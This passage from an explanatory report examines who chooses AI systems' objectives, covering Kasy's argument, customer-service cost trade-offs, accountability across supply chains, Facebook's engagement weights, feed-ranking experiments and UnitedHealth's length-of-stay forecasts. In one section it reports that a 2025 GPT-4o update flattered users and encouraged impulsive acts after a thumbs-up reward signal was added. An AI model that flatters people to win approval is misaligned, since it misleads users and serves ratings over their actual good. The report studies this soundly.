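# Who sets the objectives of AI systems, and who answers for targets that treat people as a cost to reduce

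## What an AI system's objective is and who chooses it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that take in data and produce choices, such as which post to show, which applicant to interview, or which words to write in answer to a question. A system's objective is the score people use to judge those choices. It is a measurable quantity, such as clicks, sales, prediction errors or paid hours, that they build or train the system to raise or lower. Employers, courts, banks, insurers and social networks use these systems on very large numbers of people, so the choice of objective matters well outside engineering. Somebody always makes that choice. The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy wrote in a book extract in Literary Hub that somebody has to type into a computer, "This is the measure of reward that we care about."

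A developer is an organisation that builds an AI system, and a deployer is one that uses it on its workers, customers or patients. Stakeholders are everyone the system affects, whether or not they own, buy or use it. A target is a number that an organisation's staff or software must meet, such as items packed per hour. A proxy is something easy to measure that is used in place of what people want, such as clicks in place of satisfaction.

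*The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) gives a formula for the objective of a hiring program. X is what the employer knows about an applicant, Y is what the applicant would add to profit, and c is the wage. The program learns a rule h(X), equal to 1 for "hire" and 0 for "reject", and training searches for the rule that maximizes the average of h(X) × (Y − c). That rule hires everyone whose predicted contribution exceeds the wage. The formula counts what the applicant would add to profit and subtracts the wage as a cost, but it leaves out how badly the applicant needs the job.

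### Four levels

A commercial AI product usually has more than one objective, because people set them at four levels, and different people decide at each.

The training signal is the score used to change the model itself. A large language model, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Its developer then has it write answers, rates them, and adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company puts into ChatGPT's ratings: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. People inside the company choose how much weight each signal gets, and those weights shape how the finished model behaves. Users supply some of the data by pressing thumbs-up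 and thumbs-down buttons, but they have no say in how much weight their feedback gets.

Executives and product managers pick the product metric, the number they use to judge how well the product is doing. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness, though habit would raise return visits just as well. OpenAI also had a growth target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which it missed, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

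Managers at the deploying organisation also set an objective, through a target or contract they negotiate with the system's vendor. Customer service has an unusually wide choice of units. Fisher's *The Ultimate Guide to CX AI Pricing* (2026), written for contact-centre managers, explains that vendors may charge by the minute, message, conversation, action or successful resolution. Under the outcome-based contracts described in Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product*, the vendor earns money only when the software reaches a specified result, such as a resolved support ticket. Intercom's *AI Customer Service Agent Pricing Comparison* advertises a guarantee for clients with more than 250,000 conversations a month, under which the vendor must resolve 65 percent of them or pay $1 million. The contract's definition of "resolved" therefore matters a great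 deal, including whether it counts a customer who gives up.

The company's founders and directors write its mission, which sits above the other levels. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives its mission as ensuring "that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI." Nobody can compute that, so it is not an objective in the strict sense. It guides people as they choose numerical targets at the lower levels, but leaves them a lot of room. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, the company's statement of how it wants its models to behave, write that commercial success is central to the mission because it pays for research and gives the company influence over the industry. By that reasoning, a sales target can also serve the mission. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, reads the document as giving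 Anthropic's own interests general precedence over those of its users and business customers, and complains that it contains little about how the company uses the text in training.

### A person as a cost, a constraint or a beneficiary

At any level, an objective can treat a person as a cost to reduce, a constraint to respect, or someone whose benefit counts. An invented example shows how much the difference matters. A company has to answer customers who contact it with a problem, and it can use AI alone, a person alone, or a person with AI. Each unresolved contact costs the company $4 in repeat calls and complaints, and costs the customer $40.

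| | Cost per contact | Left unresolved | Total, company's loss only | Total, customer's loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | $0.50 | 25% | $1.50 | $11.50 |
| Person alone | $6.00 | 10% | $6.40 | $10.40 |
| Person with AI | $4.00 | 5% | $4.20 | $6.20 |

Each total is the cost of handling a contact plus the expected loss. For AI alone, that is $0.50 plus a quarter of $4, or $1.50, by far the lowest of the three. Including the customer's $40 raises the loss per unresolved contact to $44. AI alone then has the highest total, $11.50, and the person with AI has the lowest, $6.20. Only the objective differs between the two columns; the software, staff and failure rates are the same.

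The ranking depends on the figures. If AI alone left fewer than about 13 percent of contacts unresolved, it would rank first on the wider count as well. A better model can therefore make the two counts agree, but only for the people whose losses are included in the wider one.

The company could also account for the customer through a constraint, a limit that every option must meet regardless of savings. Suppose it allows no more than 10 percent of contacts to go unresolved. That rules out AI alone and makes a person with AI the cheapest remaining option at $4.20, although the calculation still leaves out the customer's $40. Constraints are easy to state and check, but they give the company little reason to do better than the limit, and whoever sets the limit can choose a looser one, such as 30 percent.

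Counting a person's benefit means giving it a weight. In the welfare economics notation Kasy uses, the change in social welfare is the sum of ωᵢ × dVᵢ over everyone affected, where dVᵢ is how much person i gains or loses and ωᵢ is how much that gain or loss counts. The narrow total in the table gives the customer's losses a weight of zero, and the wide total gives them a weight of one. The choice switches from AI alone to the assisted person at a weight of about 0.34. Kasy points out that one can also start from a choice, work out the weights that would justify it, and use them as a measure of whose interests have power. A company that picks AI alone here is treating a dollar lost by its customer as worth less than about 34 cents of its own.

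The workers are a cost in both columns. Neither total includes what someone loses when the job of answering contacts goes to software.

An AI system can consider a person's interests without giving that person a say in what it does. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should follow instructions from its "principals" (Anthropic, the businesses that build on it and the users), and should consider the interests of others in the conversation without having to follow their instructions. When Claude negotiates for one person, it should be honest with the other party and considerate of them, but it does not represent them.

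### Kasy's argument

Kasy (2025) argues in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* that most controversial AI systems do what their owners built them to do, and that the controversy is over whether anyone should be doing it. For example, a program that screens out job applicants likely to join a union may work exactly as intended. Much writing on AI safety instead attributes harm to a mismatch between the designer's intention and the machine's behaviour, which Kasy holds is usually the wrong explanation.

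People can disagree about the objective of a university admissions algorithm without anyone meaning harm. Mert Geyiktepe, reporting on a talk that Kasy gave at Harvard, lists some rival aims for such an algorithm, such as the highest average test scores, more social mobility, and redress for historical injustice. A program that found high scorers perfectly would still anger people who wanted social mobility, and debugging it would not help. In Kasy's example of job-matching software, an employment agency scores the software by the share of proposed matches that end in employment, and penalises job seekers who refuse a match. The score rises when people take jobs beneath their qualifications, even though their wages and skills decline as a result.

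If the dispute is about the objective, it matters who picks it. Kasy's answer is whoever controls what he calls the means of prediction: data, computing power, expertise and energy. The argument for why so few people control them runs through what the industry calls scaling laws, formulas fitted to experiments that relate a model's errors to its size and its training data. Kasy cites one from DeepMind researchers in 2022:

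L = A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28 + L₀

L is the average prediction error, N the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D the amount of training text, and L₀ the level below which the error cannot fall, however large N and D become. A and B are constants. Because the exponents are small, a developer needs nearly eight times as many parameters to halve the first term and about twelve times as much text to halve the second. Improvement is predictable but very expensive, so the firms that wanted to lead bought data and computing power on a scale that universities and other non-commercial groups could not match. Those firms thereby also gained the choice of objective.

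This last step fits the training signal better than the deployer's target. Only an organisation that can train a large model gets to decide what its training rewards. But the company in the customer-service example may own no data centre and employ no AI researchers, and it still decides whether the customer's $40 counts, because it controls its own business. Kasy partly allows for this, writing in the book extract that objectives come more generally from those with social power, in schools and courts as well as in firms.

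As a remedy, Kasy proposes democratic control, by which he means giving the people a system affects a share in choosing what it maximises, for instance through randomly selected panels or direct votes on objectives. He argues that although nobody may be able to understand the inner workings of a neural network, citizens can understand what it maximises, which options it chooses between and what data it uses, and that these are the things they would need to debate.

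### Failures, rivals and customers

Some harms are failures to reach an agreed goal. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, all of which the company's own rules discouraged. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that this, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had held flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests and a small trial group liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and withdrew it within days.

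This does not seem to be a conflict between OpenAI's interests and the public's. In *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* (2026), the philosopher Juncheng Tao argues more generally, against Kasy, that knowing what a system should maximise does not always reveal what it does. A large network may rely on hidden proxies and accidental patterns, so technical failure remains a separate risk even when everyone agrees on the goal. Publishing the objective, or even the entire model, would not remove that risk.

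Kasy's 2024 paper offers part of an answer, though with a concession, by borrowing from the economics of incentive pay. If an employer rewards only the measurable part of a job, workers put less effort into the rest, as when teachers paid by test results teach to the test. An optimising algorithm likewise ignores whatever its designers did not measure, and this neglect gets worse as it optimises better. The ChatGPT episode looks a lot like this, because approval was easy to count but whether an answer was good for the person was not. However, someone also decided to give approval more weight and to trust the trial group over the uneasy testers, so the episode is not clearly a "failure" or a "choice". Kasy supports the word "most" with well-chosen examples, not a count of cases. The safer conclusion is that both kinds of trouble are common and need different repairs.

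Another reply accepts that companies choose their AI systems' objectives but disputes that they choose freely. David Autor (2026), an economist at MIT, raises it in a favourable review of Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction*. His example is breakfast cereal, which needs no political economy because people who dislike a cereal stop buying it. AI companies do face such pressure from customers. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after its rival Anthropic gained ground with programmers and businesses, according to a report summarised by Bloomberg Law.

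Companies that deploy AI can also give cost too much weight. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, paused hiring for more than a year while it built up its AI, but in 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, changed course on customer service. He told Fortune (2025) that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that he now wanted customers to know there would "be always a human if you want", which treats human agents less as a cost to reduce and more as a constraint. But Klarna told Fortune that, apart from taking on freelance customer-service agents, it would still not replace employees who left.

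In the invented example, if badly served customers leave, the company bears part of their $40 cost as lost business. Once an unresolved contact costs the company more than $17.50 instead of $4, the person with AI becomes the cheapest option on the narrow count, and the company would choose it even if it cared about no one. This requires customers to notice the poor service, blame the right company and have somewhere else to go. Competitive pressure also comes from paying customers, so it doesn't protect applicants whom a screening program rejects or warehouse workers whose pace a program sets.

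Autor sides with Kasy against the cereal argument, for a reason more specific to AI. He likens the gathering of training data to the enclosure movement, which turned common farmland into private property. People wrote encyclopedia articles, posts and answers for one another, and companies trained models on them without asking or paying. Staying out would hardly have helped any one person, because a model learns patterns across many people and can apply them to someone who contributed nothing. In Kasy's illustration, patients sell their records to a health insurer under a privacy guarantee so strict that adding or removing any single record barely changes what the insurer learns. Each patient gains from the sale, but the insurer still learns which publicly visible traits predict a disease, and premiums rise for everyone with those traits. Withholding one's own record would not prevent this,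 so people have no equivalent of a consumer's choice to refuse a cereal. Autor notes that much of the case would apply to any concentrated corporate power, and that Kasy does not fully address this.

### Automation and augmentation

For workers, the most consequential choice of objective is often between two uses of the same technology. Automation means that a machine does a task that a person did before. Augmentation means that a machine makes a person more capable at a task the person still does. AI alone is automation in the customer-service example, and the person with AI is augmentation. (Some economists divide technological change more finely, into five types.)

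Kasy uses a standard model to link the difference to wages. Output depends on the number of workers of each type, on equipment and on technology, and in a competitive labour market a worker's wage equals the extra output that one more such worker would add. New technology raises total output, but it can raise or lower that extra amount, and the theory alone does not determine which. Kasy borrows an example from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson of a country where unions keep firms from cutting wages or dismissing staff at will. Replacing people saves little there, so firms earn more by investing in training and in tools that raise what each worker can do. Managers in such a country may be no kinder than managers elsewhere, since they are still maximising profit but under different constraints.

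Augmentation does not guarantee employment either. In the example, a contact costs $4 with an assisted worker and $6 with an unassisted one. If the saving comes from shorter calls, the same number of contacts takes fewer paid hours, and some workers may lose their jobs unless better service brings in more work.

### Who answers when many people set the target

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) starts from the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. Under it, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a board. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

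The software cannot be the actor. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but as DeBardeleben (2026) puts it in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, it has no career or professional standing to lose, so the people and institutions around it bear the consequences. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, objects to everyday phrases like "the AI decided" because they draw attention away from the companies and authorities that program or buy the system for their own purposes.

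Even after ruling out the software, several candidates may remain. Suppose three organisations were involved in the case of the customer who is out $40. A developer trained the model on ratings that favour confident, pleasant answers. A vendor built a support agent on top of it and promised a 65 percent resolution rate. The company that bought the agent told its service manager to cut the cost per contact, and the manager closed the phone line. The developer can truthfully say that it never set a resolution rate, and the vendor that it met its contract. The manager met a target set by an executive who never saw how the model behaves when it cannot solve a problem. Each can explain a part, but no one chose to leave a quarter of customers without help, and there may be no one the customer can hold responsible.

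Scholars call this the problem of many hands, and AI makes it worse by spreading the work across firms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for how little each firm can see beyond the firms it has contracts with. Regulators expect the organisation at the end of the chain to manage the risks, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why it may not know about them. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several components interact, and so appear only in use. In recruitment, for example, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) counts more than 250 commercial AI tools on sale to personnel departments, and several vendors' products are often used on the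 same applicant. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the outcome as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

Contracts can assign responsibility for an AI system without showing the people it affects who is responsible. Anthropic says it is ultimately responsible for Claude, while businesses that build on the model take responsibility for using it appropriately on their own platforms when they accept Anthropic's usage policies. Those businesses may give Claude instructions without explaining them, and users may be unable to see the instructions. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. That instruction is fairly harmless, but one never to mention refunds unless the customer asks would be just as hard to see.

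Researchers disagree about how far this can be repaired. Many hands is one of four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. The others are blaming a bug, blaming a scapegoat, and owning a system while disclaiming liability for it. Most later researchers have treated all four as obstacles that better standards and audits could remove. Nguyen and colleagues dispute this. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they drew up 20 conditions under which accountability fails whatever effort people make, and they found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. They picked this single case partly because one of its agents had already caused a public incident, so the score is weak evidence about an ordinary company's software. Their claim also holds only while the arrangement of people, systems and institutions stays the same. A contract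 would change that arrangement if it named one party to answer for the unresolved quarter and gave customers a forum to question that party.

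## Facebook's feed ranking and the pursuit of engagement

Companies rarely publish the numbers used in their AI systems' objectives, but Facebook's became public in 2021 after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress. The documents show which actions Facebook counted when it ranked posts, how much weight it gave each one, and what its staff thought of the results.

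A social network earns more when users spend more time on it, unlike the company in the customer-service example, which could save money by giving customers less of its workers' time. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020 came from selling users' attention to advertisers. Facebook aimed to increase engagement, the industry's word for actions such as liking, commenting, sharing and watching.

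### How the 2018 formula scored a post

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell throughout 2017, and some staff feared that users would eventually leave. Product managers had been given the goal of helping people find relevant content in the News Feed, the personalised list of posts that users scroll through. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed that goal to getting friends and family to interact. He presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. Mosseri (2018) said in the company's announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together*, that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations and would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting.

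Facebook called its new product metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the launch weights from an internal note. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, a reply to an event invitation earned 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment was significant if it ran to about five words. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

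Here are two invented posts, scored with those weights. The first is a friend's holiday photo. The second is a political insult that strangers are arguing about, and all its emoji reactions are angry. The multiplier of 1 for friends is an assumption.

| | Points each | Holiday photo | Political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 40 likes = 40 | 10 likes = 10 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 6 reactions = 30 | 40 reactions = 200 |
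| Plain reshares | 5 | none = 0 | 6 reshares = 30 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 3 comments = 90 | 12 comments = 360 |
| Sum | | 160 | 600 |
| Closeness multiplier | | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score | | 160 | 180 |

The insult outranks the photo with a quarter as many likes, even after the heavy discount for strangers. Most of its points come from comments, and the formula gives a furious comment the same 30 points as a kind one. If angry reactions counted for nothing and everything else stayed the same, the insult would score 120 and the photo would rank first.

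*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook used more than 10,000 signals to predict how each user would react to a post. Facebook could weight live video by up to 600 times. Scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, so a post that Facebook considered harmful could still sit at the top of the feed after its score was halved.

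### Who set the weights, and who asked to change them

Facebook staff produced the first version in a little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to see how many more posts their authors then wrote. The company decided how to use this evidence from users in setting the weights. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the note did not mention any survey about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a lot of research had gone into MSI, that the company ran three tests before launch, and that the change was not a "sea change" because likes, comments and shares had counted before.

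The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. But many of the users Facebook's data scientists surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal posts struggled. According to an internal memo that November, negative comments on links to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and sites brought more clicks. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80 percent because of the algorithm.

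Publishers and parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own choices, and nobody could know what would have happened in Poland under the old feed. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Still, the complaints came from several countries and matched what Facebook's data scientists saw in their own data.

Staff proposed several fixes, including removing a boost for posts that the system predicted people would share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Facebook made that change for civic and health information in spring 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. According to her memo, he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The metric had begun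 as a stand-in for users' well-being but was now a reason to refuse a change meant to protect them. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, its vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimisation and that the company employed a team to deal with this.

Facebook took even longer to reduce the weight its ranking gave to the angry emoji. Its data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and "toxic" posts, and staff proposed cutting their value, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. It set the weight to zero in September 2020. Metz quotes a planning document in which staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. Merrill and Oremus report that after the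 change users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. People clicked "angry" only about once for every 147 likes, so this one weight can explain only part of the problem. Still, Facebook let a harm continue for more than a year when removing it would not have measurably reduced activity.

### What people click and what they say they want

Researchers outside the companies have tested other rankings to find out what a different objective would do. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking put first and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The user then rated all of them in random order and said whether they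 wanted to see more like them.

According to an earlier version of the paper, 62 percent of the political posts the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the newest-first feed, and 46 percent expressed hostility towards political opponents, compared with 38 percent. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely ratings vary), but liked its political choices less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm kept people on the site longer.

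Ranking posts by what people say they want can narrow the political views they see. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same posts this way, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because posts from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. They had only about 20 posts per user to sort, so a platform with a larger pool might avoid this problem.

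Replies may explain part of the gap between what people click on and what they want to see. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Users tended to follow accounts that matched their values (average correlation 0.30). But among posts from those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that matched less well (−0.15), more so for Democrats than Republicans. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that went against their values. An algorithm trained on replies would learn to show them more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this directly, and their data on individual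 engagement came from only 149 people.

Two field tests changed what people saw. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues built three feeds for 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms, and ran them for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it, compared with a newest-first feed. The third feed, which demoted the most prolific posters and toxic posts, reduced the outrage, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those on the engagement feed. The engagement feed made users think their network was more hostile to the other party but did not significantly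 change how they posted, liked or shared.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger test, in which 9,386 people used a browser extension for up to six months. The extension either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds alone or applied one of five other rankings. The new rankings narrowed the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The increase on X suggests that its existing ranking did not maximise the time people spent there.

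The gains were small, though, and users reported slightly worse experiences on average. Most of that decline came from two rankings, one that added news and one that added posts contradicting political stereotypes. A ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones reduced polarization without a significant decline in users' experience. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it did not cover phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

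In earlier experiments that researchers ran with Meta, Facebook's parent company, switching users to a newest-first feed or removing reshares had no detectable effect on polarization. Piccardi and colleagues' *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested a browser extension that moved hostile political posts up or down on X. Demoting those posts reduced affective polarization by about 2 points. Ranking clearly changes what people see, but its effect on what they believe looks small over weeks or months. None of these experiments could measure how politicians and publishers would change their posts if a whole platform changed its ranking weights.

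### From likes to thumbs-up

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer has the same weakness as a like, because it records how someone feels at that moment. OpenAI said in its first statement on the flattering GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

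The trial before launch was badly suited to catching this. OpenAI judged the update by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are closely related to the signal it had just added to training, so an update that had learned to please people would naturally do well. The company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no launch test for it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025, when it had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday it had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It promised to test for flattery, to let some users try models earlier, and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the numbers are good. Flattery may have been easier to notice than Facebook's weights because users could read it in the answers,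 while people scrolling a feed can't see the scores that determine which posts appear. As with Facebook, the company chose the measure, judged the result and decided on the remedy.

### Regulators and juries

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some power over such decisions. Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria they use to recommend content, and why some matter more than others. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Every year they must assess the risks that their design and algorithms create, including risks to children, mental health and public debate, and act to reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

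The Act does not specify what a platform should maximise or require it to publish exact weights, so platforms can still give vague answers. In 2017, before the Act existed, Facebook told the news site Mashable that emoji reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much. Switching to the alternative feed may also not undo the algorithm's effects on existing users. Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026) describes a study in which X's algorithm led people to follow new accounts, especially those of political activists, and posts from these accounts kept appearing after users switched the algorithm off.

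In February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design, including its endless scroll, broke the Digital Services Act by pushing people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false" and promised to fight it, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In July the Commission made a similar finding against Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. Meta faces a fine of up to $12 billion if it does not disable autoplay and infinite scroll, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU*.

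In November 2026, the European Commission came closer to addressing the objective itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, it objected to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system, in which the feed can draw a user into more and more of the same material. The Commission wants TikTok to change the feed, Euronews reported in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them before the Commission makes a final decision.

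In the United States, federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who say social media harmed them have sued over its design. One young woman said she became addicted as a child to platforms run by Meta and by Google, which owns YouTube, and in 2026 a Los Angeles jury held both companies liable for damage to her mental health. The jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal a few days later. Facebook took in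 more than $6 million in an average hour of 2020, so the award matters mainly if it survives appeal and other plaintiffs can win with the same argument.

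## A health insurer's algorithm for predicting length of stay

In the United States, most people aged 65 and over have Medicare, the federal health insurance, and can choose a private version called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the private insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more of that money when it covers fewer days of care. UnitedHealthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, is the largest seller of these plans, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

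In July 2019, naviHealth began managing part of the care that UnitedHealthcare's members receive after a hospital stay, and UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020. naviHealth's program, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. Patients and their families have sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used the forecast in place of doctors to end the patients' coverage. UnitedHealth denies this.

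### From the hospital to a predicted date

Suppose an 80-year-old woman breaks her hip. After surgery she moves to a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists treat her every day until she can manage at home. Her insurer covers some days at first, then reviews her progress and decides whether to cover more.

nH Predict compares her with past patients. Its database holds about six million of them, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a critical account of the company's conduct. The program then estimates how many days she will stay, how much therapy she will need, how much movement and independence she will regain, how likely she is to go back to hospital, and what help she will need afterwards.

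A care coordinator, usually a nurse or physical therapist, uses these estimates to plan the patient's discharge and to help decide when to review her case. At each review, the coordinator collects records from the facility, then either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. If the medical director decides that the patient no longer qualifies, the facility gives her a notice that her coverage is ending. She can appeal, go home, or stay and pay for the care herself.

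UnitedHealth says the tool guides care and does not decide coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that coordinators may approve care but not deny it, and that only medical directors deny it, based on each patient's records and Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. Medicare pays for a nursing facility only when a patient needs skilled care daily and cannot practically get it elsewhere. A predicted discharge date also helps the patient, because someone has to order safety equipment and arrange a home nurse before she leaves.

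Even by the company's own account, though, the forecast can affect how long a patient stays. The decision whether to deny a stay normally comes at a review, and the forecast helps the coordinator choose when to hold it. If nH Predict says 16 days and the coordinator sets a review for day 15, the physician may have to decide then about a patient whose case would otherwise have come up on day 20. This can happen even if the physician never sees the forecast. UnitedHealth says coordinators remain responsible for the schedule and set it by their own clinical judgment, so the forecast's effect depends largely on how free they are to depart from the predicted date.

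### How a forecast becomes a target

A forecast that a patient will stay 20 days describes what usually happens to similar patients. It becomes a target once managers judge staff by how far actual stays depart from it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT described internal documents in which UnitedHealth managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. Potter dates the goal to 2023. The lawsuit alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who did not follow the model, whether or not their patients needed more care.

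One percent of 20 days is less than five hours. No forecast of human recovery is that precise, so staff could hardly meet such a goal for each patient by waiting to see how the patient recovered.

The five patients below are invented. Each has a forecast of 20 days, which is exactly right on average. The last column assumes that patients who recover early go home early, and that staff end all the remaining stays on day 20.

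| Patient | Days needed | Days covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 |
| B | 15 | 15 |
| C | 18 | 18 |
| D | 22 | 20 |
| E | 33 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 17 |

The insurer saves 15 days, and 13 of them come from patient E. If managers apply the goal only to the average stay, staff can meet it by giving all five patients the days they need. But a coordinator whose patients happen to be sicker than the program allows for would still have to cut someone's stay short. The goal as reported could apply to the average or to each patient's stay.

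The shortened stays could also change the next forecast. If engineers trained a new version on the covered days in the table, it would predict 17 days for patients like these. Ending stays on day 17 would then bring the average down to 15.6. The program would seem to become more accurate because staff would be making its predictions come true. Even without this feedback, past stays are an imperfect measure of need, since they partly reflect what earlier insurers were willing to pay for.

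### Denials before and after the tool

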